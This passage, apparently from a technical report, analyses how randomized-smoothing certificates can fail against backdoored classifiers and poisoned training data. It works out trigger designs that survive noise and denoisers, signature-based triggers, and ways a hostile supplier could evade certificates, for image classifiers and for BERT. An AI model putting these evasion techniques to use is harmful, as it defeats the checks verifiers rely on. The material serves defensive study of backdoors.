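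The permitted error of 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The errors can also concentrate in rare groups. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the test images, so the proxy could falsely approve every image in 50 classes without exceeding the limit. Blohm and colleagues' guarantee likewise permits total failure on a group that makes up less than 1% of the confident images.

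## How a smoothed classifier can still carry a trigger

With 100,000 votes at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the certified radius is at most about 0.95 for any f. Many triggers are larger. The white "x" in the corner of a digit has a norm of 2.2, and a sticker on a road sign can have a norm above 30. The radius theorem does not cover triggers this large, so whether they still work on g depends on how f detects them.

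### A bright patch, worked through

Suppose a supplier delivers a street-sign classifier f for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. First, f averages the 75 brightness values in one 5 by 5 patch near a corner. If the average is above 0.45, f answers "speed limit". Otherwise, f classifies the sign correctly, and we assume it does so on every noisy copy.

The verifier certifies a photograph of a stop sign whose patch has an average brightness of 0.2. The trigger raises all 75 values by 0.5, which brings the average to 0.7. The threshold is 0.45, halfway between the two averages. The ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √75, or about 4.33. The calculation leaves out clipping, so noisy values may fall below 0 or rise above 1.

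Noise at level 0.25 moves each value a lot, but the average of 75 independent draws has a standard deviation of only 0.25/√75, or 0.029. The clean and triggered averages are each 0.25 from the threshold, which is 8.66 of these standard deviations, so a noisy copy of the clean photograph crosses it with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. All 100,000 votes are for "stop", and the clean photograph gets the maximum radius of 0.95.

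Practically every noisy copy of the triggered photograph stays above the threshold, so g returns "speed limit", and the same calculation gives this wrong answer a radius of 0.95 too. Dimming the patch by 0.1 would not restore the right answer, because that change has a norm of 0.87 and lies inside the certified ball.

Both certificates are true because the point where g changes its answer lies 2.17 from each photograph, outside the certified radius of 0.95. The trigger moves the photograph 4.33, from one certified ball across the boundary into the other. More votes would not help much, because bringing the certified radius close to 2.17 would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ unanimous votes, and a certificate for any radius above 2.17 would be false.

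A classifier that reacts to any bright corner would fail an ordinary accuracy test, because many photographs have one. So a supplier would choose a rarer pattern, such as one that raises some of the 75 values by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5. If f measures how well the patch matches this pattern, the noise averages out in the same way and the trigger is still 8.66 standard deviations past the threshold.

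### Which triggers survive the noise

The patch still works on g because f checks the average of its 75 values. Suppose f instead checked that each value is within 0.01 of 0.7. The trigger would be the same, with the same norm, but a noisy copy would pass the check with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so the trigger would have no effect on g. Smoothing removes triggers that depend on fine detail, such as the password in the lowest bits, but not those that withstand the noise.

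A trigger can survive smoothing only if it is large enough relative to the noise. If f tests for a trigger of norm T with a threshold halfway between the clean and triggered images, each image lies T/(2σ) standard deviations from the threshold. No other test better separates noisy copies of the two images. The table shows how many votes this test gives the attacker's class at σ = 0.25.

| Trigger | Norm T | T/(2σ) | Votes for the attacker's class, with the trigger | Without it |
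|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the lowest bits | 0.044 | 0.09 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| One brightness value, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| White "x" of five greyscale pixels | 2.2 | 4.5 | 99.9996% | 0.0004% |
| The 5 by 5 patch | 4.33 | 8.7 | practically all | practically none |

A change as small as the password can move at most 7% of the votes, so it can alter g's answer only where the vote is already close. A trigger needs only a single brightness value to work reliably on g while leaving the right class a large majority of the votes on clean images.

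Ordinary backdoored networks can also have triggers that work despite noise, even when nobody designed them to. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter collected four backdoored classifiers based on published attacks. The average norms of their triggers ranged from 1.04 for a single pixel to 47.5 for a large polygon, all above the maximum radius of 0.95. On an ImageNet classifier, a nine-pixel trigger with a norm of 3.08 worked on 99% of images without smoothing and on 95% with smoothing at σ = 0.25. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 59%. Sun and Kolter averaged the class scores of noisy copies instead of counting votes, so the smoothed results are for a classifier closely related to g, not g itself.

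They also trained versions of both classifiers to give the right answer on noisy triggered images, as a supplier might do to hide a trigger from anyone who studies the smoothed model. The triggers still worked on 60% and 31% of images after smoothing. The training also made the triggers less reliable without smoothing, when they worked on 93% and 46% of images. These networks evidently had difficulty learning a trigger that works on a clean image and fails on a noisy one, although a supplier can easily code such a trigger by hand.

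### A limit that holds for any model

The patch can flip the vote because its norm is 17 times σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a theorem about h̃, the average over Gaussian noise of a model h with outputs between −1 and 1. The theorem is useful when σ is large compared with the trigger.

Its first part holds for every h. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

The second part limits the loss of accuracy. If the correct output is Lipschitz with constant L and the inputs are spread evenly over a region of d dimensions, then

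average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d.

One step in their proof of the first part drops a term and does not hold as written, but the result is correct. The overlap argument for the certified radius also proves it, with a limit of 0.80‖x − y‖/σ. This limit is almost five times tighter than the theorem's, which has a constant of e√2, or about 3.84.

The second part compares h̃ at x with the correct output at x. The smoothed value averages h over points x + ε. The error of h at these points, averaged over all inputs, equals the original error of h. The correct output also changes between x and x + ε, by at most L times the length of the noise, which is typically σ√d.

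At σ = 0.25 the first part gives no protection against the patch, because the formula only limits the change in the output to 67, and the output can't change by more than 2 anyway. For the formula to limit the change to 1, σ must be at least 16.6, which is enough noise to hide any photograph.

The theorem also limits only how far the output moves, and a small move can still change the winner of a vote. Let h be 1 when f answers "speed limit" and −1 when it answers "stop". At σ = 10, the patch moves the average of h from −0.17 to 0.17, so the trigger still works on a classifier that goes by the sign of the average. Shrinking the trigger's effect from 2 to 0.34 is real protection for a model that sets a credit score.

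The accuracy guarantee is also weak for photographs. Suppose two photographs have correct outputs of −1 and 1, and their brightness values typically differ by 0.3. They are then 0.3√d apart, so L is at least 2/(0.3√d). At σ = 0.25, the theorem therefore allows an extra error of at least 3.3, although no model's average error can exceed 2. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with L no larger than d^(−3/4). With L that small, the correct output for images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 could vary by only 0.05 over all possible images.

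Smoothing may still be accurate, but the verifier has to measure its accuracy, which takes many runs of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues' formula requires about 152,000 noisy copies to estimate h̃ at one input to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence.

### The contest over the noise level

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the choice of σ as a contest between the supplier and the verifier. A verifier who knows how large the trigger is can choose a σ well above that size, but a supplier who knows σ can plant a trigger well above σ. The verifier can then add more noise and the supplier can enlarge the trigger again, but only the added noise reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

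The table shows how one-sided this can be with the patch. It lists the patch's effect at three noise levels, beside the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs for honestly trained networks. The radius column assumes 100,000 votes and that f still correctly classifies every noisy copy below the threshold.

| σ | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Votes for "speed limit" on the triggered photograph | Radius for the clean photograph | Accuracy of honest networks |
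|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.66 | practically all | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 99.999% | 1.9 | 57% |
| 1.0 | 2.17 | 98.5% | 2.1 | 44% |

In this example, the trigger works at every noise level. The patch test is a threshold on a sum, and smoothing does not move the boundary of such a test. More noise makes the votes less one-sided. The certified radius of the clean photograph stays below 2.17 at every σ, so a verifier who requires a radius of 4.33 would correctly refuse to certify it. However, the verifier would also refuse to certify a network that has no trigger but classifies poorly under heavy noise.

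A larger trigger can also be cryptographic. Noise breaks the simplest signature-based backdoor by scrambling the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that adding an error-correcting code, which supplies redundant bits for repairing errors, makes the backdoor resistant to noise much smaller than the trigger.

For example, a supplier could print a 512-bit signature on a fixed message as a square of about 23 by 23 black and white pixels, one pixel per bit. The square covers 1% of the photograph. At σ = 0.25, f misreads each bit with probability about 0.03%, so it reads all 512 correctly in 87% of noisy copies. An error-correcting code that repairs one wrong bit raises this to about 99%.

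This trigger works on g, and nobody without the secret key can find it by querying g, because that would require forging a signature. But anyone who sees the square can copy it onto other photographs. Signing the content of each photograph would prevent such copying, but f would then have to extract the same message from every noisy copy.

Keeping σ secret until the supplier has delivered f does not stop a trigger that works at every noise level, and it makes the classifier worse. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the training noise differs from the certification noise, especially if the training noise is weaker. A supplier therefore needs to know σ roughly to deliver a good classifier.

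The verifier could avoid this problem by using its own denoiser, so that f receives cleaned images. This would also change which triggers work. Sun and Kolter tested a trigger made of random noise in a 10 by 10 patch. It was highly effective without a denoiser but never worked with one in front of the classifier, even at σ = 0.12, presumably because the denoiser removed it along with the added noise. But the nine-pixel pattern survived denoising over a range of noise levels, so a supplier who expects a denoiser can choose a pattern that the denoiser keeps.

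### Just outside the certified ball

Even without a backdoor, g can change its answer beyond R. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier, which had no planted trigger, at σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for a small change that would alter g's answer. They succeeded on 17% of images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R.

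These figures are lower limits on the share of images with such a change, because a stronger search might have succeeded more often. Cohen and colleagues said effective attacks on smoothed classifiers were outside the scope of their paper. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were closer to the certified radius than those found by earlier attacks. A verifier should therefore not count on any protection beyond R.

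Later work, including *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), showed that altered inputs can earn certificates for wrong classes, as the triggered stop sign does.

*Position* concludes that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has altered the input. In its extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere gets a certificate at every input but is useless. The paper also argues that certificates may amount to "security theater" if users take them as proof of safety and drop other precautions.

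The first conclusion is right for a certificate read alone. But *Position* also accepts that if the attacker cannot move an input further than the certified radius, the attack does not change the answer. The certificate is then useful even though the verifier cannot tell whether an attack took place, provided the verifier has a reason to believe the attacker is limited in this way.

*Position* also recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because certificates help an attacker search. This is sensible against outsiders, but an attacker who works with the supplier has a copy of f and can compute the certificates independently.

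### What a verifier can add

A limit on the trigger's size has to come from what an attacker can do to the input, because knowing which trigger the supplier planted would not be enough. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports that tampering with the training data gives a classifier many effective triggers besides the intended one. In the patch example, raising the values by 0.28 instead of 0.5 is a change with a norm of only 2.4, and it still gives "speed limit" about 85% of the votes.

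The bank can sometimes justify a limit on how much an attacker can change. Suppose it checks age, income and address against documents, so that an attacker can alter only the last eight bits of the requested amount, which changes it by at most 255 dollars. If amounts are scaled so that 100,000 dollars equals 1, the change is at most 0.00255. With noise of 5,000 dollars on the amount, a lower bound of just over 52% on the winner's vote share certifies a radius larger than that, so no trigger in those eight bits can alter the answer. The other fields carry no noise, so a trigger in one of them would reach f intact, and the bank depends on its document checks to exclude it.

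A camera on a public road has no such limit, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, so covering the 5 by 5 patch would require σ of at least 1.14. A 20 by 20 square that turns from black to white has a norm of 35, and covering it would require σ above 9.

The second addition is a separate check for changes above the smoothing threshold, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the verifier should be able to detect by other means. An organisation that holds a trusted earlier copy of a document can compare the two. Without one, it has to look for signs of a trigger, which may appear in the votes. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Backdoor Smoothing* that noise rarely changes the answer on images with a working trigger, because the other features of the image no longer matter, while clean images produce more varied votes.

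They measured this variation by taking 250 noisy copies of each image and computing the entropy of the vote shares, which is zero when all votes agree. A statistical test based on this entropy almost perfectly separated batches of images with a working trigger from other batches on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs.

This can be a warning sign but not a guarantee. The test compares batches, whereas an attacker may submit one image. It also reacted to patterns that another defence had generated as possible triggers, even on networks without a backdoor, so an alarm does not prove that someone planted one. Grosse and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt to the measure, and adapting looks easy. If f gives its usual answer on one in ten noisy copies of a triggered image, the attacker's class still gets about 90% of the votes, and the predictions vary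 as much as they do for many clean images.

Smoothing can also help to find a trigger before deployment. Sun and Kolter start from one clean image and search for a change that moves the smoothed model towards a chosen class. For the attacker's class, the pattern they found often resembled the planted trigger and worked on other images, while patterns for ordinary classes had little effect on other images. This difference identified the attacker's class in all four of their classifiers. However, a search that uses only queries would not find the signature square, because no efficient search can produce a valid signature.

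The third addition is smoothing matched to the shape of the trigger. Changing the norm is not enough. The 5 by 5 patch has an ℓ1 norm of 37.5, well above the ℓ1 radius of 4.0 at which *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* correctly classified and certified 25% of ImageNet images using uniform noise. Hiding pixels at random is not enough either, because noise that hides each pixel independently with probability 0.9 hides all 25 pixels of the patch in only 7% of copies.

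Voting over vertical strips 20 columns wide works because the pixels of a patch are close together. A patch 5 pixels wide touches only 24 of the 224 strips. Suppose "stop" wins by 180 votes to 30 on the clean photograph. Whatever the patch looks like, and however f classifies the strips it touches, "stop" keeps at least 156 votes and "speed limit" gets at most 54.

But this certificate does not cover twelve altered pixels spaced at most 20 columns apart, because they reach every strip, and their combined norm can be as high as 6. The verifier has to decide in advance which shapes of alteration to guard against. Noise on the input also cannot undo what f learned from tampered data, so *RAB* (2020) adds noise to the training set instead.

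A verifier who is unsure of the trigger's shape can run both votes, one with Gaussian noise and one over strips, and act automatically only when they agree. If a change is within the certified limits of either vote, that vote gives the same answer as it would on the clean image. An attacker who stays within either limit can therefore cause a disagreement, which sends the case to a person, but cannot get a new answer accepted automatically.

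## Extending the certificate to poisoned training data

Many backdoors enter a model through its training data. Suppose the bank trains its own loan classifier on past applications bought from several brokers. One broker writes the same odd pattern into a few dozen records and marks them all "approved", so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with approval. Because the bank, not the broker, trains the model, it can add noise during training as well as to the input.

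### Training as part of the function

The radius theorem holds for any function that turns a list of numbers into a class. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats training and prediction as one function F(D, x), which trains a network on the data set D and returns its answer for the input x. The verifier adds noise to both D and x, trains a network, records its vote, and repeats with fresh noise. Each vote on a given input requires a full training run, but the same networks can vote on many test inputs.

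If the noise on the pixels is Gaussian, the theorem limits the combined size of all the changes. Suppose the attacker changes the test image by δ₀ and training image i by δᵢ. The answer stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Every poisoned image adds to the sum, so the noise needed to cover a visible trigger soon becomes impractical. The 5 by 5 patch from the street-sign example has a norm of 4.33. If it appears in 50 training images and the test image, the combined norm is 31. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the certified radius at α = 0.001 is at most 2.46σ, so σ would have to be above 12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

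### The first certificates

Wang and colleagues counted the pixels and labels an attacker changed instead of measuring the length of the change, because Gaussian noise does not suit labels. They reduced images of the digits 1 and 7 to black and white, then added noise that kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9 and flipped it otherwise. They trained 10,000 small networks, each on its own noisy version of the same 100 images. For 36% of test digits, the networks' majority answer was correct and certified against any two changes across the training pixels, training labels and test pixels combined.

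A complete backdoor must change at least a pixel and the label in one training image, and a pixel in the test image, for a total of three changes. Under this noise, the winner's share must exceed 99.931% to certify three changes. At α = 0.001, even 10,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound slightly below that, so this experiment could not have certified three changes for any digit. Wang and colleagues call the method's effectiveness limited.

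*RAB* makes a narrower claim, which is easier to certify. It compares a network trained on the poisoned images with one trained on the same images without the trigger, and gives both networks the same test input, so only the changes to the training images count against the radius. If the attacker adds one pattern δ to r images, the certificate requires ‖δ‖√r to be below the radius.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 networks at σ = 0.2, and the trigger changed a single pixel by a norm of 0.1. Of the triggered test images that fooled an ordinary network, 24.5% were correctly classified and certified. With this many networks, the largest possible radius is 0.49, which covers that trigger in up to 24 training images. A trigger with a norm of 0.5 exceeds this radius even in one image.

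The narrower claim leaves two gaps. Both networks receive the triggered test input, so the certificate shows only that the patterns in the training images did not change the answer, not that the trigger is harmless. Both also learn from the attacker's labels. If the attacker labels stop signs as speed-limit signs without adding any pattern, the two training sets are identical, so the certificate does not cover the effect of the false labels.

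*RAB* avoids training many networks when the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the training examples closest to it. If the program rounds the distances to a fixed set of levels, it can calculate the vote shares under Gaussian noise exactly rather than estimate them, so the certificate has no failure probability. In the same kind of test, the method certified 36% of triggered inputs on e-mails described by 57 numbers each, but less than 2% on CIFAR-10. It may therefore suit tabular data, such as loan records, better than photographs.

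*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) reduces the number of networks exposed to poisoned data by training each one on a small random sample of the training set. The verifier also changes some pixels and labels at random. If 0.5% of the training images are poisoned and each network draws 100 images, 61% of the networks train on no poisoned images.

Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, which for MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. In one test, the attacker could change one pixel of the test image and either one pixel or the label of each poisoned training image. When the task was to tell 1 from 7, the method correctly certified 81% of test digits with no training images poisoned, 60% with 0.5% poisoned and none with 1% poisoned. A typical backdoor changes both the pixels and the label of a poisoned image, which this test did not allow. Zhang and colleagues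 also report that the method gave no effective backdoor certificates on the full CIFAR-10.

### Tuning the noise for each image

Images close to a decision boundary tolerate less noise than others. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps *RAB*'s form of guarantee but chooses a separate noise level for each image, adjusting it step by step to increase the certified radius. It trains 1,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

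On ImageNette with a one-pixel trigger, the reported share of triggered test images that were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5 was 38% with tuned noise and 30% with fixed noise. That radius covers a trigger of norm 0.1 in about 25 training images. Tuning gave a worse result on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, where the share was 3.5% with tuned noise and 8.4% with fixed noise.

The radii for tuned noise may be too large. The Gaussian argument depends on the size of each training image's change relative to the noise on that image. Qiao and colleagues' formula instead uses the noise level tuned for the test image. In their experiments, the training levels were tuned for one step and the test levels for 100, so the two can differ. In one of their examples, tuning raised an image's level from 0.25 to 0.31. If the noise on the training images stayed at 0.25, a radius computed with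 0.31 would be about a quarter too large.

The training levels also depend on data that the attacker may have altered, but the Gaussian argument holds only if the levels are the same for the clean and the poisoned data. A verifier can avoid both problems by setting the levels without using the suspect data and using the smallest training level in the formula.

### Adding or removing whole examples

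A broker who sells records to the bank can invent entire applications, so a certificate that assumes only small changes to existing records is a poor fit. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) allows the attacker to add or remove up to R training examples with any content and any labels, and to change the test input within a stated ℓ2 distance. Unlike *RAB*, it compares the prediction under attack with the prediction for clean training data and a clean test input.

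The new method builds on the same privacy standard as the first smoothing certificate, by Lecuyer and colleagues. That certificate used a single pair of values, a factor K and a small amount t, to limit how far the winner's share could fall. The new method calculates the smallest valid t for every K and uses the pair that gives the winner the highest guaranteed share after an attack. For Gaussian noise, this gives the same limit as the half-space argument.

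The method can also combine different sources of randomness. The simplest version splits the training data into 100 parts and trains one network on each. For each vote, the verifier picks one of these networks at random and runs it on a noisy copy of the test image.

Suppose A has 95% of the vote and the attacker has added ten examples. These reach at most ten networks, so the attacker controls at most 10% of the votes. Even if all of those votes were for A before the attack, A still has 85 of the other 90 percentage points. In a two-class vote, A then keeps its majority for any test change up to 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ with unpoisoned training data.

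A second version randomizes every training step. For CIFAR-10, each step includes each of the 50,000 examples with probability 128/50,000, limits each included example's effect on the weights to a length of 1, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. A program then numerically adds up the effect of thousands of these steps. Every vote needs a separately trained network, and the paper notes that training many of them takes a lot of computation. In its results, certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 falls as the number of added or removed examples rises.

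An earlier analysis of the same training method assumed that r examples together could shift a step by no more than one example could. The paper's proof corrects this limit to r times as much, which makes the earlier certificates smaller.

For a large trigger such as a sticker, the bank can set the permitted test change to zero. The certificate then guarantees that the answer for this exact photograph, including the sticker, would have been the same without the attacker's R examples. A network trained on clean data without the sticker will often ignore it, but the certificate does not guarantee this. R must also stay small. If the training data is split into 100 parts, a poisoner who adds 100 examples may affect every network, and the certificate then guarantees nothing.

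### Noise on the weights of a downloaded model

Many organisations start from a language model that someone else trained, and they cannot repeat that training with noise. In *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) add noise to the model's weights instead. They assume an attacker who may have poisoned the original training data or edited the weights directly, and who may later insert, delete, replace or swap a limited share of the words or word pieces in a text.

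The user fine-tunes the model once (trains it further for a particular task), adding noise to the ten layers nearest the output after every step. The user then makes 20 noisy copies of the finished model, which vote on each text. Before the vote, the method searches for the passages that most affect the answer when changed and randomizes them more heavily than the rest.

He and colleagues report that, for sentences from film reviews, the certificates covered changes to an average of 35% of a text's words or word pieces, at 95% confidence. In separate tests on the language model BERT, the most successful of three attacks still worked on 45% of triggered sentences.

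The theorem behind the certificate assumes that, on clean text, the noisy model gives the same answers as one fine-tuned from unpoisoned weights. He et al. say that this holds approximately if the fine-tuning steps are small enough. But smaller steps also keep the model closer to the weights the supplier delivered. A hostile supplier can violate the assumption, and the user has no unpoisoned weights to compare the delivered ones with.

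The theorem also assumes that the trigger lies inside the passages the search marked. If the search misses the trigger, the method randomizes it less than the formula assumes, and the stated radius is too large. The supplier knows how the search works and can design the trigger to avoid detection.

The ordinary radius theorem can certify noisy weights without these assumptions, but only against tiny changes. If all twenty votes are for A, then A's share is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.08 standard deviations of the noise. He and colleagues report a noise variance of 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1 and the radius is 0.11. This is the total change allowed across all the noisy layers of a model with about 110 million weights. A supplier who plants a backdoor can change the weights by far more, and can also change layers that receive no noise.

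### Who runs the training

Qiao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who can only alter the training data, those who control the training, and those who edit the finished model. Their certificate covers only the first kind and assumes that the defender runs the training. The other certificates based on noisy training need the same assumption, because their error probability comes from noise that the verifier draws.

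Here too, the verifier must draw the training noise after the poisoner has handed over the data. Suppose each of 1,000 networks trains on 100 examples drawn from 13,000, and a poisoner controls 65 of the 13,000. If the poisoner cannot predict the draws, the poison reaches about 39% of the networks. A poisoner who knows the seed can work out which positions in the data set the networks will use most often and put the 65 examples there. The poison would then reach about two thirds of the networks, enough to decide the vote.

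The test input should also be fixed before the verifier draws the noise. In ordinary smoothing, the bank can draw fresh noise for every application, but here that would require training another 1,000 networks each time. If the bank reuses the networks, correcting α for 10,000 inputs lowers the largest radius at σ = 0.2 from 0.49 to 0.43. As with reused noise, the correction does not cover an attacker who studies the networks and then picks an input on which their votes are misleading. The bank should therefore keep the networks secret and replace them regularly. Zhang and colleagues also list the need to retrain after a fixed number of predictions as a drawback of probabilistic methods.

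A bank that pays an outside firm to train the 1,000 networks has to check the work, because the firm could deliver 1,000 networks with the same backdoor, and their unanimous votes would produce the largest possible radius. If training is exactly reproducible, the bank can choose the seeds itself, wait for delivery, then retrain 100 networks picked at random and compare the weights. If all 100 match, the bank can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 6.7% of the 1,000 networks differ from what retraining would produce.

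The bank can then assume that every false network voted for the winner and subtract those votes. For a unanimous vote at σ = 0.2, this reduces the certified radius from 0.49 to about 0.26, and the total error probability rises to 0.002. The spot check works here because the bank only needs an upper bound on the share of false networks and doesn't have to find a hidden input.

Even when training is done correctly, the certificate does not rule out an attack built into the starting network. The experiments in *RAB* and the 2026 privacy work both start from networks already trained on other images. Their certificates compare two sets of training data, using the same starting network for both. If that network already outputs "speed limit" when a certain sticker is present, and further training leaves this behaviour intact, then all 1,000 copies will give that answer. The sticker would still work,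 even though a certificate for this photograph would correctly rule out the broker's data as the cause.
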